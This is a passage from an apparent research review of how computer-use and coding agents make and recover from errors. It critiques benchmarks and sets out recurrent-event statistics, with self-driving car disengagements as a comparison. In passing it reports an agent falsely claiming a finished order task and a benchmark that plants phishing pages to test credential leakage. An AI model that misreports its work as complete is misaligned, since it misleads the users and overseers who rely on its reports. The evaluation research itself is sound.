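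When all errors on OSWorld tasks are counted in the same way, recovery looks slower than it does from the two-step median. At least half of the recoveries took two steps or fewer, but agents recovered from only 54.8% of errors. They had therefore repaired roughly 27% of all errors within two steps, or somewhat more. They reached 50% only after about nine-tenths of the eventual recoveries had happened, well into the long tail of recovery times. On Web tasks they never reached 50%. This measure understates recovery if step limits interrupt many repairs, because it counts an interrupted repair as a failed one.

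### Recovered errors and completed tasks

Repairing an error doesn't guarantee that the agent completes its task. Of the 1,259 runs, 727 contained at least one error, and Duan and colleagues grouped these by how many of their errors the agent repaired:

| Errors recovered in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

In ReInBench, two-fifths of the runs in which the agent repaired every known error still failed. The annotators may have missed an error in some of these runs, and the agent may have run out of steps in others. A fifth of the runs with no recovery succeeded, so an unrecovered error is not necessarily a terminal failure.

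A run with a partial recovery has at least two errors, while many runs in the bottom row may have just one. Runs with more errors probably involve harder tasks or weaker models, which could explain why repairing only some errors appears no better in the table than repairing none. A fair test would compare runs with the same number of errors, on the same task and with the same model.

Duan and colleagues also looked at whether recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later ones. They paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run. When the two errors were the same type, the agent recovered from the later one in 76.0% of pairs, compared with 47.5% when the types differed. They conclude that recovering from an error helps agents with similar errors.

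The 76.0% should be compared with the recovery rate for later errors of the same type that follow an *unrecovered* error. Without that comparison, it may reflect only that some types of error are easier to fix. Suppose agents learn nothing from experience, and half of all errors are of an easy type, with a 90% recovery rate, while half are of a hard type, with a 20% recovery rate. Easy errors then make up 82% of the recovered ones, so the chance of recovering from a later error of the same type as a recovered one is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 77%, which is close to the observed 76.0%.

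Counting pairs also gives some runs far more weight than others. A run in which the agent makes the same mistake fifteen times and fixes it each time produces 105 pairs, and the study has only 200 same-type pairs. The later recovery was at least as fast as the earlier one in 79.4% of the same-type pairs where the agent recovered both times. That figure includes ties, which must be common when most recoveries take a few steps.

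### Predicting whether to wait or intervene

If operators could tell early which errors an agent will fix by itself, they could step in only for the rest. Duan and colleagues built a predictor called ReCoF to do this. Its input is the task's goal and up to five steps of the run, ending with the step where the error occurs. Several classifiers trained on past errors use the text and screenshots to estimate whether the error will persist. A language model, given the same steps, answers yes or no. A logistic regression combines these predictions, and the weight it puts on each classifier can change with the language model's answer.

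The main score is macro-F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and gives equal weight to recovered and unrecovered errors. ReCoF scored 73.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 68.8% for the best competing method. The corresponding scores were 74.2% and 72.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 73.0% and 61.7% for Kimi K2.5. The 1.3-point lead for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is smaller than the standard deviation of ReCoF's score across five training seeds, which was 3.4 points.

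The test set contained 238 errors, and the published scores imply that the agents failed to recover from 94 of them. ReCoF would have raised about 95 alarms, about 65 for errors that persisted and 30 for errors that the agent went on to fix. It would have missed about 29 persistent errors. Overall, its predictions were right about 75% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting recovery.

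These results probably overstate what ReCoF could do in a live run, because the researchers tell it where the error occurred. In practice another program would have to find the error first. More importantly, Duan and colleagues did not carry out any interventions. ReCoF can identify errors that an agent is unlikely to fix alone, but outside help might not fix some of them either.

### Restarting agents from their own failures

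Hu and colleagues tested three more recent models, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, along with three smaller open models. Their tasks span several desktop applications, so a mistake in one can carry over to the next. In one example, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished.

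The researchers let each agent attempt the tasks and traced each failure to its root cause, which they define as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which the task was still solvable. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, and the researchers then replayed the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps past the root cause. The same agent took over from there with the record of its earlier steps, no warning about the error, and up to 100 more steps. The ranges below cover six takeover points, and an agent gets credit if it completes the task in at least one of three attempts.

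| Model | Noticed the error | Completed the task | Completed simpler tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |

Noticing the error made little difference. Averaged across all six agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed the error succeeded, compared with 12.2% of the others. Agents often identified the problem but left the damaged files or records as they were, or repaired only some of the consequences.

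These completion rates are much lower than the 54.8% in ReInBench, but an agent in ReInBench only has to remove a particular error, while an agent in CUA-Recovery has to finish the whole task. The choice of errors matters just as much, because a root cause is by definition an error that the agent has already failed to undo once. Suppose again that errors come in two equally common types, with recovery probabilities of 90% and 10%. Agents then recover from half of all errors. Nine in ten of the remaining errors are of the harder type, so with one more try at each, agents recover from only 18% of them. The low rates for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 therefore don't show that these models seldom correct their mistakes.

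The same selection makes it hard to compare models. GPT 5.5 fails less often than the others, so its failures may come from unusually hard situations. Only 69 of the 2,250 test states came from GPT 5.5 and 139 from Claude Opus 4.8, with each group spread across six takeover points. Hu and colleagues report that GPT 5.5's completion rate falls from 25.5% to 18.9% between 20 and 25 steps after the root cause, and suggest that agents struggle once the screenshot of the original mistake has dropped out of their context. That may be true, but with so few states the drop could easily be due to chance. The later takeover points also exclude runs that had already ended.

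### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid selecting errors by outcome if they cause the errors themselves. They then know when each error began and can check that the task was solvable. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) started from runs in which a computer-use agent had succeeded. They replayed each run's actions several times and kept only the runs that succeeded every time. They then returned to a point midway through each run, drove the agent off course for a few steps, and tested whether it could get back on course.

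Their strict standard for recovery requires that the screen match the earlier state and that the original run's remaining actions still complete the task when the researchers replay them from the recovered state. The replay guards against damage that doesn't show on the screen. For example, an agent may overwrite a file that the user wanted to keep while tidying a folder. The standard also excludes cases where an agent leaves the error in place and finishes the task another way, which Duan and colleagues would count as recoveries.

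Agents that carried on from the planted error rarely met this standard. The success rate rose more than tenfold when the researchers used a separate recovery procedure, which gave the agent a picture of the target state and a description of what to restore. The agents were therefore able to undo some errors that they left in place when unprompted. But an agent in ordinary use won't have a picture of the right state unless someone or something has already worked out where it went wrong.

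Instructions also made a large difference in *CredLeakBench* (2026), which plants a phishing page in the agent's path and counts a recovery when the agent logs in through a trusted route without leaking a password or other account information. Across seven models, the recovery rate ranged from 0% to 27.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked any of this information, but it never recovered either. A security policy raised the rate for Gemini 3.6 Flash from 2.2% to 34.4% but did not raise it for GPT-5-mini. An agent with a recovery rate of zero may therefore have stopped safely or continued unsafely. Stopping may well be the better outcome for a user whose account is at stake.

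Planted and natural errors probably give different recovery rates. Planted errors tend to be simple. Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors, such as clicking in the wrong place, make up 71.2% of the errors in GUI-Reflection, an earlier dataset with planted mistakes. They account for only 19.1% of the root causes in CUA-Recovery, where most failures began with a bad plan, a misreading or a decision to stop too early. A wrong click is usually visible on the next screen, but 78.1% of the errors in CUA-Recovery stayed hidden for at least three steps.

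An agent also tends to have a reason for making a natural error. If it orders the wrong quantity because it misread a table, it will probably think the order is right on review. An agent that finds itself in the wrong window because a researcher put it there has no such belief, which would make the planted error easier to fix. But natural errors also include many trivial slips that agents correct at once, and a researcher studying serious failures might not plant those. The recovery rate for planted errors could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones, and it can't be used as an estimate of the natural rate unless the two are compared on the same agent and tasks.

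### Testing whether help works

To find out whether an intervention helps, researchers have to compare runs with and without it from the same starting point. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using an agent based on the small model Qwen3-14B that carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through a task, they showed the agent an outdated observation from two actions earlier. They then split the run into two copies, either immediately or up to four actions later. One copy continued unchanged. In the other, the agent took an extra "look" action and received the current observation, which the researchers call a refresh. The model always produced its most likely output, so the refresh was the only difference between the copies.

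In the first set of 106 tasks, an immediate refresh had these effects:

| What the agent had seen | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Net change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated observation | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |
| Correct observation | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain from the refresh when observations were outdated runs from −2.8 to 16.0 points, so the average benefit is uncertain. In a second set of 100 tasks, the gain was 4 points. Separate counts of rescued and ruined runs are more informative than the average. In the first set, the refresh rescued 17 runs but ruined ten that would have succeeded without it, for a net gain of seven tasks.

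It is also unclear why the refresh sometimes worked. In another 67 tasks, a refresh four actions after the outdated observation rescued ten runs. Eight of these also succeeded when the agent took the extra action but never saw the result, so they didn't need the new information. Perhaps the extra action alone changed what the agent did next, which could hardly make things worse in a run that was about to fail. However, simply asking the agent to rethink its plan raised success by only 1.5 points.

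Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to decide when to refresh. It estimates p₀, the probability that the agent will complete the task without a refresh, and p₁, the probability that it will do so with one. From these it calculates

value of refreshing = (1 − p₀) × p₁ − λ × p₀ × (1 − p₁)

where λ is the weight on disrupting a run that would have succeeded. If λ is 1, the value is simply p₁ − p₀. Xiao and colleagues set λ to 2, and their program refreshes only if the value is positive and both an observation error and a failure look likely enough. This addresses the gap in ReCoF, which predicts what will happen without help but not what help would change.

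Across 300 test runs, the program raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, a gain of 3 points (confidence interval 0.7 to 5.7). It refreshed 49 runs, rescuing 11, harming 2 and leaving the outcome of the other 36 unchanged. A simpler program that refreshed whenever the observation looked faulty, about as often, rescued 6 and harmed none. The one-point difference between the two programs could be due to chance, so it is not yet clear that predicting the benefit of help works better than detecting that something is wrong. The test runs were also unusual because three-quarters of them contained a planted error.

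Other interventions have had effects of a similar size. *TraceGraph* (2026) compared ways to continue software repair tasks after an agent reached a state similar to those where earlier runs got stuck. Across three models, 40.4% of the continued runs succeeded with the standard settings. Making the model's choices more random raised this to 43.5%, and adding a note to its instructions raised it to 42.9%. The note worked better for Qwen3.6, while randomness worked better for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

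Experiments that compare recovery actions need to report each action's success rate as well as which one won. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that an experiment that records only the winner can't distinguish two actions that work 90% and 80% of the time from two that work 20% and 10% of the time. An operator would want to know which case applies before relying on either action.

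Going back to an earlier state can also help. Bang and colleagues took tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed and used a language model to find the step where it went wrong. Restarting one step before the error solved more tasks than restarting from the beginning, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts.

### Training agents to recover

Recovery rates also depend on training. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to recover from its own failures in a command-line terminal. They first let the model fail at a task and saved the state of the machine. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from that state, and they trained the small model on the attempts that succeeded. In a second stage, the small model made sixteen attempts of its own to recover from the same failed state, and the training reinforced the ones that completed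 the task.

The trained model completed 34.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 20.2% for the original model. A version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in place of the second stage completed 28.0%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the recovery practice accounts for about six more completed tasks.

In one example, an agent had to start a virtual machine that accepted connections on port 2222, but a process from an earlier attempt was still using the port. From this state, the model with ordinary training kept changing the processor and network settings and never resolved the port conflict. The model with recovery training found the process using the port, stopped it and restarted the machine.

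Xie and colleagues also report higher recovery rates for all five types of error they examined, although the rate was still at most 32% for every type except misuse of terminal commands. The higher rates partly reflect the better test scores, because annotators were not allowed to mark any error in a successful run as unresolved. A model that completes more tasks will therefore tend to have a higher recovery rate even if it corrects no more errors. Training may also have improved abilities other than recovery. The trained model correctly answered 93.3% of the problems in a mathematics competition, up from 73.3%, and these problems involve no machine state to repair.

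Hu and colleagues controlled better for the effect of extra training. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries and another on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The original model detected 19.9% of the errors it inherited from its own failed runs. Training on successful runs raised this to 23.6%, and training on recoveries raised it to 35.2%. On tasks without an inherited error, the copy trained on recoveries completed 24.5% and the other copy completed 13.8%.

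When this model took over at the root cause in tasks that Kimi-K3 had failed, it also completed 16.6% of them, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. Part of that advantage may not come from training, because Kimi-K3 had already failed to fix these errors and a different model might have found some of them easy. The published comparison doesn't include the untrained model on the same errors. The trained model still rarely completed tasks after its own errors. It completed 4.7% when it took over at the root cause, up from 1.2% before training, and none when it took over 20 steps later.

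## Counting repeated errors within a run

An agent that recovers from an error may make another in the same run. In ReInBench, 727 runs contained at least one error, for a total of 1,403 errors. Recurrent-event models use all of these errors, while an analysis that stopped at the first error in each run would lose 676 of them, nearly half.

These models start from a count. Let N(t) be the number of errors in a run up to and including step t. It starts at zero and rises by one with each error, and statisticians call it a counting process. Its intensity is the probability of an error at the next step, given everything that has happened in the run so far:

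λ(t) = P(error at step t, given the run's history before t)

The intensity works like a hazard, except that it continues after the first error and drops to zero only when the run ends. Because the history includes earlier errors, two runs can have different intensities at the same step. The mean cumulative function averages over all such histories:

M(t) = E[N(t)]

An analyst can estimate the expected number of errors per run by step t without knowing whether one error makes the next more likely.

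### Six errors in three runs

Suppose run A errs at steps 10 and 30, and observation stops at step 60. Run B errs at step 20 and fails terminally at step 40. Run C errs at steps 10, 15 and 50, and observation stops at step 60. A first-error analysis uses three of the six errors. It also treats A and C as identical, since both first err at step 10.

The estimate of M is the sum, over all steps, of the number of errors at each step divided by the number of runs still going. The table shows this calculation twice. In the last column, each ratio is also multiplied by the estimated probability that a run has not yet failed.

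| Step | Errors | Runs still going | Errors per run still going | Probability of no terminal failure yet | Errors per run started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 15 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 6 | | 2.17 | | 2.00 |

The figure of 2.17 comes from treating the end of run B as censoring, as if an operator had stopped watching. It estimates how many errors a run would make by step 60 if nothing ended it early. In effect, the calculation adds half an error to run B's count at step 50, because one of the two remaining runs made an error there. This is reasonable only if run B would have behaved like A and C had it continued, which is doubtful for a run that was about to fail.

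The figure of 2.00 comes from a method that the statisticians Ghosh and Lin developed for patients who may die during a study. In symbols, with d(s) errors at step s and n(s) runs still going,

M(t) = sum over steps s ≤ t of S(s − 1) × d(s)/n(s)

where S is the survival curve for terminal failure. A run that has failed for good makes no more errors, so the method adds none for it. The result is the number of errors to expect from each run that someone starts, which is the right figure for planning how much checking or cleaning up the runs will need. Here it equals the six errors divided by three runs, because observation did not cut off any run before step 60. If agents can also finish their tasks successfully before then, S should fall at those endings too.

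An agent can have a low M because its runs fail terminally before more errors can occur. If runs B and C had both failed terminally at step 12, the three runs would have contained only three errors, and the Ghosh–Lin estimate would have fallen from 2.00 to 1.00. The mean count should therefore be reported with the probability of terminal failure by the same step (its cumulative incidence).

### When a repeated mistake is a new error

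The count also depends on where one error ends and the next begins. In ReInBench, an error lasts until the agent recovers, and it counts as a new error if it recurs after that.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotouille*, followed mistakes past the point of recovery. Their agent, which used the now outdated GPT-4o, worked in a simulated kitchen where a station such as a cutting board must hold a single item before the agent can use it. The agent often broke this rule, for instance by stacking one onion on another and trying to cut both. The researchers distinguished four courses that a run could take after such a violation:

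| After the agent breaks a rule | Their label | Errors under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| It never recovers | No recovery | 1 |
| It recovers and breaks no more rules | Not repeated | 1 |
| It recovers, then tries the same action at the same type of station | Repeated | 2 or more |
| It recovers, then breaks the same rule with another action at another type of station | Not repeated | 2 or more |

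The last row shows why such labels can't replace a count. An agent that overloads the cutting board, clears it and then overloads the stove has made two errors, although the researchers say that it did not repeat its mistake. An analyst who wants to distinguish types of error can keep a separate count for each type.

Among the failed runs that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attributed to broken rules, the agent had recovered in 10 of 17 on tasks without time delays and repeated the mistake in one of those ten. On tasks with delays, such as waiting for water to boil, it had recovered in 21 of 52 and repeated the mistake in nine. The figures leave out runs in which the agent recovered, erred again and still succeeded. The tasks with delays use stoves, fryers and sinks as well as cutting boards, which gives the agent more chances to break the same rule. Limited memory may also have contributed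 to the repeated mistakes. To save money, the researchers showed the agent only its reasoning and action from the previous step, so it could not look back at a mistake it had corrected ten steps earlier.

The simple rule fails in another of their runs. The agent needed a stove to cook some chicken, but a slice of bread was on it. The agent repeatedly picked up the bread, which cleared the stove, and then put it back on the stove to free its hands. If clearing the stove counts as a recovery, each cycle adds a new error and a new recovery, and a run that makes no progress appears to recover constantly. A better criterion would require the recovery to last, or to let the agent do the next part of the task. By that criterion, the agent made one error and never recovered.

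A single false belief can also cause mistakes that look different. Wang and colleagues treat everything that follows from the same initial fault as one episode, so a loop that returns in a new form after a change of plan counts as the same error. They recorded a second fault only if it was causally independent of the first and contributed to the failure, and they found one in 34 of their 95 failed runs. In eight of those, the second fault was in the software around the agents. Their scheme records at most two faults per run, so a run with two recorded faults may have had more.

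Counting every visible symptom instead can produce large numbers from very few runs. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reports that 32 of 36 detected action loops (89%) were followed by another loop later in the run, and 22 by another loop of the same pattern. Every loop except the last in a run is followed by another, so the 89% is not strong evidence that one loop leads to another. If the detector counted every loop, the four with no later loop were each the last in their run, so only four runs had any loops, with an average of nine each. A detector that fires several times during one long loop would give the same result.

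The rule for counting errors also determines when a run is at risk of a new one. Suppose an agent makes four errors in 60 steps and spends 40 of those steps in error. If it can make a new error while an old one persists, its error rate is 4/60, or about 7% per step. If a new error can begin only after a recovery, the agent is at risk for only 20 steps, and its rate is 4/20, or 20% per step. Agents can make a second error during the first, as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent did when it misread the closing rule of its vending business. An analyst who allows for overlapping errors should treat the run as at risk throughout and record which errors overlap.

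### Models for the rate of errors

The mean cumulative function describes how many errors occur, but it doesn't relate them to the conditions in which the agent works. The Andersen–Gill model does this by extending Cox regression, the standard regression method for survival data, to repeated events:

λ_i(t) = Y_i(t) × λ₀(t) × exp(βx_i(t))

Here Y_i(t) is 1 while run i is at risk and 0 otherwise, λ₀(t) is a baseline rate that all runs share, x_i(t) describes conditions such as the model version or the length of the context, and the coefficient β measures their effect. The first error and the tenth have the same baseline, so in this model earlier errors don't change the rate of later ones unless x_i(t) includes the number of earlier errors. That could suit an agent that processes separate invoices and starts each one with a fresh context. It would suit an agent building a single piece of software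 much less well, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

The Prentice–Williams–Peterson model gives each successive error its own baseline. A run is at risk of its second error only after it has made its first, and at risk of its third only after the second. For the kth error,

λ_ik(t) = Y_ik(t) × λ₀ₖ(t) × exp(βₖx_i(t))

Separate baselines suit an agent whose first error changes its later behavior, perhaps because the agent becomes more careful or damages a file it needs later. But each baseline is estimated from fewer runs than the one before. In the example above, all three runs become at risk of a second error, but only run C becomes at risk of a fourth, so analysts usually pool the later errors. The runs that reach a fourth error are also likely to be the harder ones, so a rising baseline doesn't prove that the earlier errors did any harm.

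Both formulas measure time from the start of the run. Another version of the Prentice–Williams–Peterson model restarts the clock after each event, so λ₀ₖ depends on the time since the last event. The choice of clock changes the estimates even in the small example. Run C makes its second error at step 15, when only A and C have made a first error, so the estimated hazard is 1/2 with time measured from the start of the run. If the clock restarts at each error, C's second error comes at five steps. All three runs continued for at least five steps after their first error, so the estimate is 1/3.

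For an agent, the restarted clock should normally begin at the recovery. If run A took until step 14 to correct its first error, its second error came 20 steps after the first but only 16 after the recovery, because the repair took four steps. Time since the last recovery makes sense when the recovery resets something, as when an operator restores a checkpoint and clears the context. Time since the start is better when the risk depends on how full the context is or how far the task has advanced. An Andersen–Gill model can include both, with one as the time scale of the baseline hazard and the other as a covariate in x.

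A step limit can bias estimates when the clock restarts after each error. A run limited to 60 steps that makes its first error at step 50 can be observed for at most ten more steps. Runs that make their first error late may also be easier, with longer intervals between errors. If so, the limit cuts off long second intervals more often than short ones, and the agent appears to err faster after its first error than it really does.

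The gamma frailty model allows some runs to be more error-prone than others for reasons that nobody has recorded:

λ_i(t) = u_i × λ₀(t)

The frailty u_i is constant within a run and varies between runs according to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance φ. A run with u = 2 makes errors at twice the average rate from beginning to end. If μ is the mean number of errors by a certain step and all runs continue that long, the variance of the number is

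Var[N] = μ + φμ²

Without frailty, the variance would equal the mean. A frailty model suits an agent whose tasks vary widely in difficulty. If the frailty belongs to the task, all runs on the same task should share one value of u.

### Why errors come in clusters

Agents that have already made several errors in a run tend to make more. One error may cause the next, for instance by putting a false statement in the agent's context. Statisticians call this event dependence. Some runs may also be harder throughout, and so have more errors early and late without any error causing another. The distinction matters to an operator because removing a false statement from the context should help if it is causing further errors, whereas restarting the agent on a task that is too hard for it will probably lead to the same problems.

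The two explanations are difficult to separate because a frailty model also predicts that the rate will rise after an error. Each error is evidence that the run is a difficult one. If Λ₀(t) is the number of errors an average run makes by step t, the expected rate after n errors is

λ₀(t) × (1 + φn) / (1 + φΛ₀(t))

Suppose that an average run has made two errors by now and φ is 1. The formula multiplies the baseline by 1/3 for a run with no errors and by 5/3 for a run with four. The second run is therefore expected to err five times as fast, although none of its errors did anything to cause the others. If each error did raise the rate by exactly this formula, the logs would have the same probabilities. No amount of data from separate runs can then tell the two apart without some further assumption. (The later errors in ReInBench's pairs raise the same problem.)

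SWE-agent, a coding agent that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits software through a set of special commands. Its attempts to make an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed attempt the chance of eventual success fell to 57.2%. The drop could mean that a failure makes later attempts less likely to succeed, or that some edits were harder from the start. The second explanation alone could produce these figures if 9.5% of the edits were impossible for the agent and every attempt at the others had an 86% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. About 22% of first attempts would then fail, and 57.2% of those would involve an edit that the agent could still make.

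Comparing steps within the same run removes the effect of differences between runs that last for the whole run. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 office and software tasks three times. He focused on 515 model-task combinations in which some attempts succeeded and others failed. For each task, he listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, and he called any use of a tool outside this list off-canonical. After one off-canonical call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-canonical, against a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and allows each run its own average rate, so constant frailty can't explain it.

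Difficulty can still vary within a run. An agent may reach a part of the task that requires several calls to an unusual tool, and those calls will be adjacent even if none is a mistake. Off-canonical calls are not necessarily errors either, since an agent may find a good route that few others took. The method probably understates the association slightly, because subtracting a run's own average from a short sequence makes neighboring calls look less alike. With about 23 pairs per run, the understatement might be five points.

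Lee's estimate suggests a much weaker process than the one he infers, in which deviations reinforce each other until the run fails. If the effect passes only from one call to the next, a deviation raises the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points at the next call, about 5 points at the second and about 1 point at the third. In total, one deviation leads to 0.29 more. The association was somewhat stronger in runs that failed (24.7 points) than in runs that succeeded (20.7 points), but neither figure is large enough for deviations to multiply on their own.

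The clearest evidence that errors can cause later errors comes from an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then tested its accuracy at a later turn. Because they chose which histories contained errors, the effect could not be due to some runs being harder. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not count again at every later turn.

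By turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, which the researchers attribute to the length of the context. It fell further as they increased the share of planted errors. Larger models were no less susceptible, but the effect disappeared in recent models that reason before answering, so it may matter less for today's agents, most of which use such models. However, arithmetic in a conversation is simpler than an agent's task. An agent may save a wrong total in a spreadsheet and read it back 50 steps later, and reasoning before each answer won't necessarily reveal that the number is wrong.

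A model can include both explanations:

λ_i(t) = u_i × λ₀(t) × exp(γN_i(t − 1))

Here γ measures how much each earlier error changes the rate, while φ again measures the variation in u. Software can estimate both from ordinary logs, but how much it attributes to each depends on the assumed formulas. Repeated runs on the same task help separate the two if the difficulty comes from the task, because it also affects the other runs. They help less if the difficulty comes from something early in a single run, such as a bad plan. Researchers could estimate γ more directly by planting errors in a random subset of runs, as Sinha and colleagues did with their histories.

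### Self-driving cars in California

The fullest application of recurrent-event models to AI systems is to self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the test driver has to take over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyzed reports from December 2017 to November 2019 for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, whose cars had 479 disengagements in about 4.3 million miles.

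Their basic model makes the rate for car i on day t proportional to the distance it drove:

λ_i(t) = λ₀(t) × x_i(t)

where x_i(t) is the distance in thousands of miles and λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements per thousand miles at that time. The companies reported mileage by month, so the researchers divided each month's total evenly among its days. Given λ₀, the model treats disengagements as independent. The researchers tried three standard formulas for λ₀, including one from software testing, the Musa–Okumoto model,

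λ₀(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t)

in which the rate starts at θ₂ and declines if θ₁ is above zero. They also fitted a flexible curve that could take almost any shape. The formulas agreed reasonably well with this curve except for Pony AI.

Waymo's estimated rate fell from about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.05, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to about 0.1, although its high starting rate came from two cars that drove little. Zoox's remained at about 0.6. Hong and colleagues added a gamma frailty for each car and found almost no variation between cars. The largest estimate of φ was 0.02, for Zoox, and all four p-values were above 0.8. So little variation is plausible for cars that run the same software, but the data are sparse, with Cruise's 304 cars averaging only half a disengagement each over the two years.

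Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same records in September 2026. They totaled each company's disengagements by month and estimated a constant percentage change in the rate per mile. An ordinary Poisson model assumes that the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean, but they found that the variance was about twice the mean for Waymo and about three times the mean for Pony AI, so they widened the standard errors to match. The intervals in the last column are based on these wider errors.

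| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement, but Waymo's trend is no longer distinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring its cars rather than report progress. Their best estimate for Waymo, a fall of 2.1% a month or about 40% over two years, is still close to the earlier one. The analyses differ in how certain that fall is, and the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a rise of more than a quarter over the two years. Even with the uncorrected standard error of 0.011, the estimate of −0.021 fell just short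 of the usual threshold for significance.

One analysis found almost no variation between cars, while the other found excess variation between months. Both can be right, because a difficult route or a faulty software update can affect the whole fleet at once, in which case the frailty applies to the month rather than to individual cars. Some of the excess may also come from assuming a steady monthly change, which fits Pony AI's steep early fall poorly.

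### What carries over to software agents

Exposure matters as much for agents as for cars. Cruise had fewer disengagements than Waymo but more per mile, and an agent that makes ten times as many tool calls as another has more opportunities to err. Registries of AI incidents usually don't record how much the systems were used, so they can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

Steps are a less reliable measure of exposure than miles because an agent's own errors affect how many steps it takes. The Gemini agent in Vending-Bench accumulated exposure throughout its idle period, and if nobody counted new errors then, its error rate per message fell. For some purposes it would be better to count only the actions where a given error was possible. For example, an agent can't send a duplicate payment on a step where it reads a file.

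The frailty results for cars probably don't apply to agents. Cars in one company's fleet have similar software and drive similar roads, while a single agent may fix a typo in one run and rebuild a database in the next. Variation between tasks is therefore likely to be much larger than variation between cars, and the model should allow for it even if copies of the agent are identical. The excess variation between months does have a counterpart in agents, because a web service that fails for an afternoon may cause errors in every agent that uses it. An analysis that treats those runs as independent will give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

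Engineers changed the cars' software during the two years, so a falling rate could reflect repairs and improvements. An agent's software normally stays the same during a run, so a change in the rate has more to do with the task, the context and earlier errors. An analysis of agents therefore needs two time scales, one for steps within a run and one for successive versions of the agent.

The models can also describe how an error in one component leads to an error in another. Pan and colleagues describe simulations of a self-driving car in which researchers planted errors in three modules that detect objects or locate the car. The intensity for module m was

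λ_m(t) = λ_m⁰(t) + sum over other modules n of λ_mn(t)

where the first term covers the module's own errors and each λ_mn covers those that earlier errors in module n trigger. Models that treated the modules as independent fitted worse. The same equation could apply to an agent's memory, planning and tools, or to several agents that pass work to each other. It would need logs that show where each error began and which component received its output.

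Disengagements are easier to count than agent errors because the event ends when a person takes over. The reports miss dangerous behavior that the driver didn't act on, but nobody has to determine when the car recovered. An agent often continues with the error in place, and it may make another, repair both or fail for good. Pan and colleagues found no field records from software agents that would support even the simpler analysis. They recommend logging each event with the number of tool calls or hours worked, the version of the system, the state of its memory and the permissions in force. Counting repeated errors would also require logging the step at which each error began, the step of any recovery and how the run ended.

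## Modelling movement between working, erring and failed states

The state of a run at every step can be worked out from a log that records when each error began, when the agent recovered and how the run ended. Multistate models use this information to estimate how likely a run is to be working, in error or failed at any later step. A count of errors isn't enough to estimate this because it doesn't show whether the agent recovered. An agent that has made five errors may be working again, while another may still be stuck in its first.

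### A chain with three states

Wang and colleagues describe a small model of this kind. At each step, a working agent makes an error with probability q. An agent in error recovers with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise remains in error. A failed run stays failed, so failure is an absorbing state. (They call the three states clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed.) The probabilities form a matrix K, with one row for each state the run can be in now:

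| From | To working | To erring | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Erring | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

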